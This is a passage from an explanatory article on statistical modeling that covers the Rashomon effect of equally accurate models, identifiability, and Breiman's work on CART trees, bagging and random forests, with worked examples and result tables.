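# Two cultures of statistical modeling and the Rashomon effect of equally accurate models

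## Models, error and three ways an account can fail to be unique

In statistics and machine learning, the Rashomon effect is the existence of many different models that predict the same data about equally well. Leo Breiman, a statistician at Berkeley, named the effect in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), an article about how statisticians should work. He divided data analysts into two cultures. In the data modeling culture, analysts assume that a particular random process generated the data and draw conclusions from its fitted parameters. In the algorithmic modeling culture, they treat the process as unknown and judge a prediction method by its accuracy on new data.

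The Rashomon effect matters because people use models to explain outcomes as well as to predict them. A doctor who sees that a model of patient survival puts a large weight on one blood test may conclude that the test measures something important. If an equally accurate model puts no weight on that test, the doctor's conclusion depends on which of the two models the analyst happened to fit.

### Functions, error and data

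Breiman pictured nature as a black box that takes inputs x and produces an output y. For a hospital patient, the inputs might be age, blood pressure and test results, and the output might be survival. A model is a function f that takes the inputs and returns a prediction f(x). Most models have parameters, which are numbers that the fitting procedure sets. A model class is the set of all models the procedure can choose from, such as all linear models with five inputs.

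Choosing among candidate models requires a score. A loss function measures how wrong one prediction is. For a numerical output, the usual loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. For a category, it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is the share of wrong predictions.

Analysts fit a model on training data and then measure its average loss on test data that they kept out of the fitting. They separate the two because a flexible model can overfit, meaning that it matches chance features of the training cases and then does badly on new ones. In a 1970s project to forecast the next day's ozone in Los Angeles, Breiman used the first five of seven years of records for fitting and the last two for testing. Test error estimates the expected loss on future cases, provided that they come from the same source as the old ones.

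When data are too scarce to set a portion aside for testing, the analyst can reuse them through cross-validation. The analyst splits the cases into, say, ten parts, fits the model on nine, tests it on the tenth, repeats this until every part has served once as the test, and averages the ten errors. The bootstrap shows how much a model depends on which cases the analyst happened to collect. It draws cases at random from the data, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original, so some cases appear several times and others not at all. The analyst then refits the model on many such samples and compares the results.

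### Four kinds of model

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs, b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …. The weights, also called coefficients, are those that minimize the sum of squared errors on the training data. The weight b₁ is the change in the prediction when x₁ rises by one and the other inputs stay the same.

Logistic regression handles outcomes with two possible values, such as survival and death. It computes the same kind of weighted sum, s, and passes it through the curve 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which converts any number into a probability. A sum of 0 becomes 50%, and a sum of 2 becomes about 88%.

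A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions. A case enters at the top, and each answer sends it left or right until it reaches an end point. The tree's prediction for that case is the average output, or the most common category, of the training cases that ended there. The fitting procedure builds the tree from the top down, choosing at each branch the question that best separates the training cases that reach it.

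A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit in a hidden layer, one between input and output, takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' values. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps that reduce the loss, so two runs on the same data usually finish with different weights.

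It is much easier to get an account of the data from some of these models than from others. A person can read the coefficients of a regression or the questions in a tree. A network with thousands of weights has nothing comparable to read, so anyone who wants an account of it has to construct one.

### Identifiability

Statisticians call a model identifiable when different parameter values always imply different observable data, so that unlimited data would single out one setting. Whether this holds can depend on the data as well as the model. For example, if the two inputs to the linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ are equal in every case ever recorded, perhaps because someone entered the same length twice by mistake, then the weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) give identical predictions.

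| Weights | Prediction when both inputs are 1 | Prediction when both inputs are 5 | Prediction when the inputs are 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 10 | 4 |

Any pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits the data equally well. The data determine the sum of the weights but not how it is divided between the inputs, and more cases of the same kind would not change that. The data would not support an analyst who fits (2, 0) and concludes that only the first input matters.

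A new kind of evidence, such as a single case with unequal inputs (as in the last column), could break the tie. So could an extra criterion. If the analyst asks for the weights with the smallest sum of squares, the answer is (1, 1), with a total of 2 against 4 for each of its rivals. This answer is unique, but it depends on a criterion that the analyst supplied and that may not lead to the truth about the two inputs.

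In a broader sense, a problem is identifiable when the evidence and the stated criteria together leave only one possible answer. The answer might be a list of weights, a function or an explanation, and researchers who write about non-uniqueness do not always distinguish between them.

### Different parameters, one function

Two networks can have different weights and still return the same output for every input. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) describes two ways this happens in any network built from ReLU units. The first is to reorder the units of a hidden layer, keeping each unit's incoming and outgoing weights with it. This doesn't change the function, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 orderings. The second is to multiply a unit's incoming weights and its constant by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights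 by the same number. For example, changing a unit's incoming weight from 3 to 6 and its outgoing weight from 2 to 1 leaves the network's output the same, provided the unit's constant is also doubled.

Nobody can recover a network's exact weights from its behavior alone. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) therefore examines conditions under which the function determines the weights up to reordering and rescaling. Some networks of every size and shape meet these conditions, but for others, weights that differ in further ways also produce the same function.

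Reordering is mere relabeling, and rescaling is not much more. There are freedoms that go deeper. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyzed networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinear step. Such a network multiplies the input x by one table of weights, W₁, to get the hidden values, and multiplies those by a second table, W₂, to get the output. Choose any invertible matrix Q, replace W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹, and the two changes cancel:

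W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x

The hidden values have changed from W₁x to QW₁x. Since Q may stretch some directions and shrink others, two inputs that had similar hidden values before may have quite different ones after. Braun and colleagues chose a solution in which the hidden values, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant, and the network still performed its task of placing items in a hierarchy with the lowest possible error.

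A tie-breaker works here much as it did for the two equal inputs. The solutions with the smallest sum of squared weights all share one pattern of similarities between hidden values, and the training data determine that pattern.

### Different functions, about the same error

The Rashomon effect occurs when models give different answers for some inputs but have about the same average error. Breiman took the name from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which a bandit, a samurai's wife, the dead samurai (speaking through a medium) and a woodcutter give conflicting accounts of how the samurai died.

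Outside statistics, the term "Rashomon effect" covers much more than models. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) borrows a definition from film scholarship in which the effect combines a difference of perspective with "equally plausible accounts, with the absence of evidence to elevate one above others". In machine learning the evidence is usually the error rate, so which models count as equally good depends on what "about the same" error means. Later researchers made this exact by choosing a tolerance, and they call the set of models whose error is within that tolerance of the best model's the Rashomon set.

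A small change to the two-input example produces the Rashomon effect. Suppose the inputs are equal in 999 cases out of 1,000, the remaining case has inputs 3 and 1, and the output is always their sum. The weights are now identifiable, since only (1, 1) fits every case. But (2, 0) and (0, 2) are each off by 2 on just one case, so their average squared error is 0.004, and few analysts would reject a model for that. If someone had misread that one case's output as 5.5 instead of 4, (2, 0) would be off by 0.5 and (1, 1) by 1.5, so the wrong weights (2, 0) would have the lower error.

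Two models with the same average error can also disagree about many individual cases. Suppose each model sorts 100 patients into two groups and misclassifies 10 of them, an error rate of 10%. The models agree about every patient if they misclassify the same 10, but they disagree about 20 patients if their mistakes don't overlap.

### One network, several explanations

The remaining situation arises even with a single network whose weights are fixed. An investigator can run the network on any input and read every number inside it, which leaves no doubt about the data or the training. But it may still be unclear how to describe the computation.

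Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behavior by the computations its parts perform, often by finding a circuit, a subset of the parts that carries out the behavior. Such an explanation includes a claim about which algorithm produces the behavior and a claim about where in the network that algorithm runs.

The XOR function outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One method of computing it checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then returns 1 if only the first check succeeds. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then returns 1 if either check succeeds. The two methods give the same output for every input, so a network's outputs can't show which one it uses. Looking inside the network might, because the intermediate steps differ. When both inputs are 1, both checks succeed in the first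 method and both fail in the second.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested that expectation on a network small enough to search exhaustively. They found that more than one algorithm met the field's usual criteria, as did more than one location for each algorithm. They borrowed the term identifiability from statistics, and call a method of explanation identifiable if, under fixed standards, exactly one explanation is valid. Two explanations can both be right if they answer different questions about a network or simplify it to different degrees. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible only if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

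### Why evidence for one is not evidence for another

The hidden units of a ten-unit network can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, all of which give the same output for every input. Counting these orderings as rival models would suggest a huge Rashomon effect where there is none. Close competitors can also exist when the best-fitting weights are unique, as in the regression with 999 equal cases and one odd one.

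Ambiguity in explaining a single network is likewise separate from differences between networks. The fact that two algorithms both fit the internals of one trained network doesn't show whether a second training run would have produced different predictions. Removing the ambiguity would not remove the Rashomon effect either. As *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out, even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set, and another run could have produced an equally good model that works differently inside.

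The number of good models is a poor guide to how much their predictions differ, and so to how much the choice among them matters. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained networks in pools of 100, varying one source of randomness at a time, such as the starting weights or the order of the training cases. For each pool they counted the models close to the best accuracy and measured the share of cases on which at least two of those models gave different predictions. Varying the starting weights often produced fewer good models than varying the order of the cases, but more disagreement among them.

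Apicella and colleagues also took pairs of models that gave the same answer to the same case and used four standard methods of scoring inputs to compare which inputs each answer seemed to depend on. Low agreement on this measure does not prove that one network has several explanations, because the measure compares two different networks. The scores also cover only the inputs associated with a prediction, so they don't identify the mechanism inside either network that produced it.

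## Unstable trees and the invention of bagging, 1984 to 1996

When two models fit almost equally well, changing a few cases in the data can change which one the analyst selects. Breiman worked on this problem through much of the 1990s. It is easy to see in decision trees, which he had helped popularize. His remedy, called bagging, improved accuracy by combining the predictions of many trees instead of relying on one.

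### How CART grows and prunes a tree

The first regression tree algorithm was published in 1963, but statisticians paid it little attention at first, according to Loh's *Fifty Years of Classification and Regression Trees* (2014). Interest revived with CART, a method that Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone presented in their 1984 book *Classification and Regression Trees*. In one application, researchers in San Diego had recorded 19 measurements on each of 215 heart attack patients and wanted to identify those likely to die within 30 days. CART produced a test of just three questions, about the patient's lowest blood pressure in the first 24 hours, age, and whether the heart was beating unusually fast. According to the American Mathematical Society's *How to Grow and Prune a Classification Tree*, this test was more accurate than any other then known, and the choice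 of questions indicates that the three factors play an important role in survival. An equally accurate tree with different questions would weaken the case that these three factors are important.

To find the best question at each branch, CART measures how mixed a group of cases is by its impurity, usually the Gini measure:

i = 1 − Σ pⱼ²

Here pⱼ is the share of the group that belongs to category j. The impurity is 0 when every case has the same category and 0.5 when two categories are equally common. For every input and every possible cut-off, CART calculates how much the question would lower the impurity, weighting each of the two new groups by its share of the cases. It keeps the question that lowers the impurity most, then repeats the search inside each new group.

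A standard example has 150 irises, 50 from each of three species, so the impurity before any split is 1 − 3 × (1/3)², or 0.667. Asking whether the petal is at most 2.45 cm long puts all 50 flowers of one species in one group, with impurity 0, and the other 100 in an evenly mixed group, with impurity 0.5. This lowers the impurity by 0.667 − (2/3) × 0.5, or 0.333. A second question, about petal width, mostly separates the two remaining species, and the finished tree misclassifies only 6 of the 150 flowers.

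If CART went on until every group was pure, the tree would overfit. Stopping as soon as the gains become small is not safe either, because a weak question sometimes opens the way to a strong one. CART therefore grows the tree to its full size and cuts it back, using a score that charges a price α for each end point:

(error on the training cases) + α × (number of end points)

Suppose a branch with four end points gives the tree an error rate 3 percentage points lower than a single end point would. That is a reduction of 0.01 for each of the three extra end points, so CART removes the branch once α reaches 0.01. Raising α from zero produces a sequence of smaller and smaller trees, and CART chooses one by cross-validation.

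### Near ties between questions

CART never revises an earlier question. Suppose that 50 of 100 patients died, and that a question about blood pressure puts 40 of the deaths and 10 of the survivors in one group, while a question about age puts 40 of the deaths and 11 of the survivors in one group. CART chooses blood pressure because it reduces impurity by 0.180, against 0.168 for age. Suppose we then remove two survivors whom the blood pressure question put in the group with most of the survivors and the age question put in the group with most of the deaths. CART now chooses age, which reduces impurity by 0.187, against 0.175 for blood pressure. The two groups below the first question therefore contain different patients, and CART has to choose every later question for those groups. It may use blood pressure further down the tree or not at all.

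Near ties are common when inputs are correlated. A critic of the early tree methods pointed out in 1973 that a tree may use only one of two highly correlated inputs, which can mislead people about the importance of the other. Loh notes that CART can help detect this because it also looks for stand-in questions that sort the cases in nearly the same way as the chosen one. But CART is biased toward inputs with many distinct values, which offer more cut-offs to try and so are more likely to be chosen even if they have nothing to do with the outcome.

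In the mid-1990s, Turney's *Bias and the Quantification of Stability* described how instability made engineers lose confidence in trees, even when Turney could show that the predictions were accurate. Turney's group grew the trees to help the engineers understand why a manufacturing process sometimes had a low yield. The engineers had good reasons to think that the causes stayed much the same over time, but new batches of data from the same process gave radically different trees.

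Turney proposed to measure stability by growing one tree on each half of the data and counting how often the two trees agree on randomly generated cases. The cases need to be random because trees that use different but correlated inputs give much the same answers on ordinary cases, just as the weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) gave the same answers when the two inputs were equal. Such trees differ only on cases that break the correlation.

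### Instability in regression

Breiman's own idea of instability came from simulations with linear regression. Analysts with many inputs often use subset selection, which keeps a few inputs that fit the data well and gives the others a weight of zero. *Better Subset Regression Using the Nonnegative Garrote* (Breiman, 1995) gives the example of a regression with 100 cases and 40 inputs. Removing one case and repeating the selection usually changes the chosen inputs for at least some subset sizes, and can change the equation drastically.

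The same article also analyzes real data, 330 days of ozone readings from Los Angeles, with 44 candidate terms built from eight weather measurements. Subset selection produced an equation with five terms. The nonnegative garrote, a new method of Breiman's that shrinks some weights and sets others to zero, produced one with seven. Their estimated prediction errors were close, at 10.0 and 9.0. Both equations had a strong temperature term of about the same size, but they were otherwise dissimilar and would have given a reader different ideas about what drives ozone.

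Breiman also simulated data from a known equation and found the 100 ten-input regressions that fitted best. Their errors on the training data were almost the same, but their true errors varied widely. The Rashomon effect requires nearly equal errors on new cases, so this is not quite an example of it, but in 2001 Breiman linked instability to the existence of many good models.

Ridge regression instead keeps every input but limits the sum of the squared weights, which pulls them all toward zero. When the inputs are uncorrelated and on the same scale, subset selection keeps a weight if its size exceeds some threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero, while ridge regression divides every weight by the same number. Suppose the threshold is 2 and a small change in the data moves an estimated weight from 1.99 to 2.01. The final weight jumps from 0 to 2.01 under subset selection, but only moves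 from 0.995 to 1.005 under ridge regression with a divisor of 2.

### The cost of not knowing the best model

*Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection* (Breiman, 1996) extended this contrast to other methods. Many of them produce a sequence of models from simple to complex, such as regressions with one, two or three inputs, or trees with more and more end points. Breiman called a procedure unstable if a small change in the data can cause large changes in that sequence. This informal definition sets no threshold for "small" or "large". He classed subset selection, CART and neural networks as unstable. His stable examples were ridge regression and the nearest-neighbor method, which predicts from the most similar training cases.

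An analyst with a crystal ball would choose the model in the sequence with the lowest true error. A real analyst has to choose the one with the lowest estimated error. Breiman called the difference between the true errors of these two models the predictive loss:

predictive loss = PE(chosen model) − PE(best model)

PE is the prediction error on new cases. Instability increases this loss because the errors jump from one model in the sequence to the next, making the lowest error hard to find. Breiman calculated how the expected loss grows with the number of inputs, M, when the inputs are uncorrelated and the test set is as large as the training set. The loss stays below a fixed limit for ridge regression but grows like the cube root of M for subset selection, so eight times as many inputs would double the loss for subset selection.

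He then simulated 500 data sets with 60 cases and 30 inputs each, and used cross-validation to choose the models. The average predictive loss was 10.5 for subset selection and 3.6 for ridge regression. For comparison, unavoidable noise contributes 60 to the prediction error. In his earlier simulations, the best model that subset selection produced had often been better than the best ridge model, but the analyst couldn't tell which of the subset selection models it was.

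Breiman found that he could stabilize subset selection by altering the data. He added random noise to every output, left the inputs unchanged, and reran the whole selection. Averaging the predictions from 50 such rounds cut the average predictive loss from 10.5 to 4.9. Leaving out ten cases at a time, instead of adding noise, reduced the loss only to 7.1. He thought a better method than either probably existed.

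Averaging had a drawback, since the average of many six-input equations generally uses far more than six inputs. It also did no better than the garrote, which needs only one fit. But Breiman knew of no stable version of CART or of neural networks, so averaging was more useful for those methods.

### Bagging

In Breiman (1996), *Bagging Predictors*, resampling takes the place of added noise. The name is short for "bootstrap aggregating", and for trees the procedure is as follows:

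1. Draw a bootstrap sample from the training cases.
2. Grow a large tree on this sample and prune it, using the original training cases to choose the size.
3. Repeat the first two steps many times. Breiman used 50 trees to predict categories and 25 to predict numbers.
4. Run each new case through all the trees. Average their predictions if the output is a number, or take the most common answer if it is a category.

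Each bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the cases and repeats some of the others. These changes hardly affect the result of a stable method, but they are enough to make CART produce a different tree each time.

### Why averaging and voting help

Write φ for the prediction that a tree makes for a particular input. It depends on the training set. Imagine an unlimited supply of training sets from the same source, and let φ_A be the average prediction over all of them. If the true output is y, the average squared error of a single tree is

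E[(y − φ)²] = y² − 2yφ_A + E[φ²]

where E means the average over training sets. The average of a squared quantity is never less than the square of its average, so E[φ²] is at least φ_A². Therefore

E[(y − φ)²] ≥ y² − 2yφ_A + φ_A² = (y − φ_A)²

The right-hand side is the squared error of the averaged predictor. The two sides differ by E[φ²] − φ_A², the variance of the prediction across training sets, so averaging reduces the error more when the method is more unstable.

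For example, suppose the true output is 10 and three equally likely training sets lead to predictions of 8, 11 and 14. The squared errors are 4, 1 and 16, which average 7. The averaged prediction is 11, with a squared error of 1. The difference of 6 is the variance of the three predictions. The remaining 1 comes from the predictions being too high on average, which averaging can't correct. Breiman (2001), in *Using Iterated Bagging to Debias Regressions*, later described bagging as a method that reduces variance but leaves this systematic error, or bias, relatively unchanged.

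The inequality does not prove that bagging always helps, because it applies to an average over fresh training sets, while an analyst usually has only one set and must imitate the others by resampling it. Resampling introduces its own error, so bagging helps only if it reduces variance by more than that error.

Voting can improve accuracy even more. Suppose that cases with a certain input belong to category 1 with probability 0.9 and to category 2 with probability 0.1. A tree grown on a random training set predicts category 1 only 60% of the time. Its chance of being right is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.58. A vote among many such trees picks category 1 every time and is right with probability 0.9, the highest any method could reach.

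This works because the trees choose the likelier category more often than the other one. If they chose it only 40% of the time, a single tree would be right with probability 0.42, while the vote would always pick category 2 and be right with probability 0.10. Averaging numerical predictions over fresh training sets cannot increase the expected squared error, but voting can make a poor classifier worse.

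### Results on real and simulated data

Breiman tested bagged classification trees on seven data sets of moderate size. For each of the six real ones, he set aside a random 10% of the cases for testing and used the rest to grow one ordinary CART tree and 50 bootstrap trees. He did this 100 times with different random divisions and averaged the error rates. For the seventh, the simulated waveform data, he generated new cases each time. He also used four larger data sets, the last four in the table, which each came with a fixed test set.

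| Data set | Error of single tree (%) | Error of bagged trees (%) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform (simulated) | 29.1 | 19.3 | 34% |
| Heart attack survival | 4.9 | 2.8 | 43% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 3.7 | 37% |
| Ionosphere radar signals | 11.2 | 7.9 | 29% |
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 23.9 | 6% |
| Glass types | 30.4 | 23.6 | 22% |
| Soybean diseases | 8.6 | 6.8 | 21% |
| Distorted images of printed capital letters | 12.6 | 6.4 | 49% |
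| Satellite images of soil | 14.8 | 10.3 | 30% |
| Space Shuttle controls | 0.062 | 0.014 | 77% |
| DNA boundaries | 6.2 | 5.0 | 19% |

Bagging lowered the error on all eleven data sets, but the largest percentage reduction in each group is weaker evidence than it looks. The Shuttle test set had 14,500 cases, and the 77% reduction was a fall from nine mistakes to two. In the heart data, only 77 of 779 patients had died, and Breiman included each death nine times to balance the categories. He did this before dividing the data into training and test sets, so almost every death in a test set had a copy in the training set. The error rates for the heart data, with and without bagging, are therefore poor guides to accuracy on new patients. Without the heart data, the reductions on the moderate-sized data sets run from 6% to 37%.

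The letter and waveform data give firmer support. On the letter data, bagging cut the number of mistakes in 5,000 from about 630 to about 320. On the waveform data, no method can get below an error of 14%, and bagging removed about two-thirds of the error above that minimum. Breiman guessed that the improvement on the diabetes data was small because the single tree was already near the limit. The best of 22 methods in an earlier comparison had an error of 22.3% on those data.

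For numerical outputs, bagging reduced the squared error by 21% to 46% on five data sets. A small number of trees gave most of the benefit. On the waveform data, ten trees lowered the error from 29.1% to 21.8%, 25 trees lowered it to 19.4%, and going from 50 to 100 made no difference.

### When bagging does nothing or does harm

Breiman also bagged a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each new case the category of the most similar training case. On six data sets, bagging left the error rate unchanged to the first decimal place. Each training case has about a 63% chance of appearing in a bootstrap sample, so the nearest neighbor is in most of the samples and its category usually wins the vote.

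Breiman used a simulation with subset selection to show how bagging can do harm. He generated 250 data sets of 60 cases and 30 inputs for each of three settings, in which 3, 15 or 27 of the inputs had a real effect. For every subset size from 1 to 30, he compared ordinary subset selection with bagging over 50 bootstrap samples. With only three real effects, ordinary subset selection was nearly optimal, and the best bagged model was no better than the best ordinary one. With 15 or 27, the best bagged model was substantially better.

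But in all three settings, bagging increased the error once the subsets became large enough. A regression that uses all 30 inputs is fairly stable because the procedure no longer has to choose among them. Bagging then has little variance to remove, and the error from using bootstrap samples in place of new training sets outweighs the gain.

In *Analyzing Bagging*, Bühlmann and Yu (2002) traced the benefit mathematically to hard decisions, such as a tree's choice of cut-off. A simple example is a rule that outputs 1 if the average of the data is at or below a cut-off and 0 otherwise, with the cut-off exactly at the true mean. With plenty of data, the rule outputs 1 for about half of all data sets and 0 for the rest, which gives a variance of 1/4 that more data does not reduce. The bagged version outputs the share of bootstrap samples whose average is at or below the cut-off. That share is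 equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12, a third as large. A plain average involves no such decision, and bagging leaves it unchanged. For the selection of inputs by significance tests, Bühlmann and Yu found that bagging helped where the decision was close and did slight harm where there was little instability.

### The loss of the readable tree

Breiman acknowledged that bagging gives up "a simple and interpretable structure" in return for accuracy, a trade he would take further with random forests. A doctor could memorize the three questions of the heart attack test, but fifty bagged trees may use different questions in different orders, and their vote does not reduce to a short list. Bagging also does not show which of the trees, if any, describes the process that produced the data. Breiman was still looking for a readable alternative, and he wrote in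 his *Annals of Statistics* article of the same year that he was exploring whether a more stable, single-tree version of CART was possible.

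## Random forests, 1997 to 2001

Bagging stops improving after a few dozen trees, partly because all the bootstrap samples come from the same training data and share its quirks. If the data happen to include unusually many patients who survived with very low blood pressure, most of the samples will too, and most of the trees will make the same mistake, which averaging can't remove.

Suppose that the predictions of B trees each have variance σ² across possible training sets, and that any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

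ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B

Adding trees shrinks only the second term. If σ² is 10 and ρ is 0.3, the variance is 3.14 with 50 trees and 3.07 with 100, and it never drops below 3. Halving the correlation would lower that limit to 1.5. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman (2009) use this formula in their textbook chapter *Random Forests* to explain Breiman's 2001 method, which makes the trees less alike without making each one much more variable.

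### The forerunners

In *Random Forests* (2001), Breiman credited several people who had already added randomness to trees. In 1997, Yali Amit and Donald Geman grew shallow trees to recognize handwritten characters. They defined a very large number of geometric features and searched only a random selection at each branch. Breiman wrote that his own ideas started from this work. In 1998, Tin Kam Ho proposed giving each tree its own random subset of the inputs to use throughout. That same year, Thomas Dietterich picked the question at each branch at random from the best few.

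Breiman used "random forest" for any collection of voting trees in which each tree depends on an independent draw from the same random source, so bagging also produces a random forest. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2024) note in *Why do Random Forests Work?* that the name now usually means a specific procedure that combines bootstrap samples with Amit and Geman's random choice at every branch.

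### The algorithm

1. Draw a bootstrap sample from the training cases.
2. Grow a tree on it. At each branch, pick F of the M inputs at random and use the best question that CART can find about those F inputs.
3. Keep branching until the tree reaches its full size, and do not prune it.
4. Repeat the first three steps, typically 100 times or more.
5. Combine the trees' predictions by vote or average, as in bagging.

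Breiman tried two values of F. One was 1, so each split used a randomly selected input and CART determined only the cut-off. The other was roughly log₂M + 1, rounded down, which is 6 for a data set with M = 60 inputs.

The random choice matters most when one input is clearly the best. In the heart attack data, which has 19 inputs, nearly all bagged trees would split first on blood pressure if it were by far the best input. In a forest with F = 5, blood pressure is available at the first branch in only about a quarter of the trees, and the rest must split on another input first. The forest therefore uses some inputs that a single tree would narrowly pass over at every branch.

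### Out-of-bag error

Each bootstrap sample leaves out about a third of the cases, which can then be used to test the forest. For each training case, the analyst counts the votes of only the trees whose samples did not include it and compares the result with the true answer. The share of wrong answers is the out-of-bag error. Breiman cited his earlier experiments as evidence that this estimate is as accurate as one from a test set the same size as the training set. Hastie and colleagues describe it as almost identical to the estimate from cross-validation that leaves out one case at a time, which would require refitting the forest for every case.

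The out-of-bag error estimate for each case uses only the trees that were not trained on that case, about 37 in a forest of 100. Error falls as trees are added, so the estimate is somewhat too high unless the forest is large enough for the error to have leveled off. On Boston house price data, for example, the out-of-bag squared error was 11.6 and the test error was 10.2.

The out-of-bag estimate also assumes that new cases will resemble a random draw from the old ones. Out-of-bag cases are chosen at random, so if the data contain several records from each patient, a tree may be tested on a patient whose other records it was trained on. *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark of prediction methods for data in tables, gives two examples of grouped data in which random splitting badly distorted both the error estimates and the ranking of methods.

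### Error converges as trees are added

Breiman proved two theorems about forests. The first is that the error rate approaches a fixed limit as the number of trees grows. For any case, each new tree votes for category j with some fixed probability, so by the law of large numbers the share of votes for j approaches that probability. The argument covers all possible cases at once because a fixed training set can produce only finitely many different trees. The limit is the error of a forest with infinitely many trees. It can still be high, because voting doesn't help with cases that most of the trees get wrong.

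### Strength and correlation

The second theorem gives an upper bound on the limiting error. The margin of a case is the share of trees that vote for the right category minus the share that vote for the most popular wrong one. The forest gets the case wrong when the margin is negative. The strength of the trees, s, is the average margin over all cases. With two categories, trees that are right 80% of the time have a strength of 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6.

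If s is positive, a negative margin lies more than s below the average. Chebyshev's inequality says that a quantity with variance V lands at least a distance d from its mean with probability at most V/d². So

error ≤ (variance of the margin)/s²

To bound the variance, give each tree a score on each case: 1 if it is right, −1 if it picks the most popular wrong category, and 0 otherwise. The margin is the average of these scores over the trees. As in the formula for averaged predictions, only the correlated part of the variance survives when there are infinitely many trees. The variance of the margin is therefore at most ρ times the average variance of a tree's scores, where ρ is the mean correlation between the scores of two trees. A squared score is never more than 1, so the average variance is at most 1 − s². Putting these together gives

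error ≤ ρ(1 − s²)/s²

Breiman expected this bound to be loose, but offered it as a guide to what makes a forest accurate, namely strong trees and a low correlation between them. The bound was very loose in his own simulation, which used data with ten categories and 1,000 yes-or-no inputs, each carrying very little information. He trained the forest on 1,000 cases and tested it on 4,000. With F = 25, the strength was 0.28 and the correlation 0.065, so the bound was 0.065 × (1 − 0.0784)/0.0784, or about 76%, while the forest's actual error was 2.8%.

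| Inputs tried at each branch | Average error of one tree | Strength | Correlation | Bound on forest's error | Forest's test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.069 | 0.012 | 251% | 10.7% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.22 | 0.045 | 88% | 3.0% |
| 25 | 60% | 0.28 | 0.065 | 76% | 2.8% |

The bound is useless as an estimate here, and in the first row it doesn't constrain the error at all, but it ranks the three forests correctly. Trees that were wrong 60% of the time combined into a forest with an error rate close to 1.0%, the lowest any method could reach.

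For numerical outputs Breiman proved a simpler bound. If the trees' predictions are right on average, the forest's squared error is at most ρ times the average squared error of its trees, where ρ is now the correlation between the trees' errors. This bound can be tight. On the Boston data the trees' average error was 26.3 and the correlation was 0.45, so the bound was 11.8, and the forest's out-of-bag error was 11.6.

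Changing F affects both strength and correlation. On sonar data with 60 inputs, Breiman varied F from 1 to 50 and grew a total of 400,000 trees. Strength stopped rising at about F = 4, but correlation kept rising. As a result, the error was lowest at around 4 to 8 inputs and then rose slowly. On the larger satellite data set, strength kept rising as F increased, and the error fell slightly.

### Results against trees, bagging and Adaboost

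The method to beat in 2001 was Adaboost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in 1996. It is a form of boosting that grows trees one after another, gives more weight to the cases that the latest tree got wrong, and combines the trees in a weighted vote. Breiman compared Adaboost with forests on 19 data sets, using out-of-bag error to choose between his two values of F. Seven of the 19 had also appeared in his bagging experiments, so the older results can be compared with the new ones.

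| Data set | Pruned CART tree (%) | Bagged trees (%) | One tree from the forest (%) | Forest (%) | Adaboost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 29.1 | 19.3 | 34.0 | 17.2 | 17.8 |
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Ionosphere | 11.2 | 7.9 | 12.7 | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 23.9 | 33.1 | 24.2 | 26.6 |
| Glass | 30.4 | 23.6 | 36.9 | 20.6 | 22.0 |
| Letters | 12.6 | 6.4 | 19.8 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
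| Satellite images | 14.8 | 10.3 | 17.2 | 8.6 | 8.8 |

Each tree in the forest is, on average, less accurate than a pruned CART tree on all seven data sets, yet the forest beats bagging on six. Small differences between the bagging and forest columns mean little, because Breiman ran the two sets of experiments years apart with different random divisions of the data.

Across all 19 data sets, the forest had a lower error than Adaboost on 12 and a higher one on seven. The gaps ranged from 5.6 points in the forest's favor, on liver disease, to 2.6 points against it, on vehicle shapes. A variant that split on random weighted sums of three inputs did better, beating Adaboost on 14 data sets and tying on three. The forests had 100 trees and Adaboost usually had 50, but the forests were still much quicker to grow. On a data set of handwritten zip codes, 100 trees with F = 1 took four minutes on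 Breiman's Macintosh, while the Adaboost run took almost three hours.

Forests had a clearer advantage when some of the training labels were wrong. Breiman changed 5% of the category labels at random in nine data sets. Adaboost's error rose by 43% on the breast cancer data and 49% on congressional voting records, while the standard forest's rose by 2% and 6%. Adaboost keeps adding weight to cases it gets wrong, so mislabeled cases, which it keeps getting wrong, gain more and more weight.

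The results were more mixed for numerical outputs. Forests had a lower error than bagging on seven of eight data sets, but on three of the eight they had a higher error than adaptive bagging, a method Breiman had designed to reduce bias.

### Forests against newer methods

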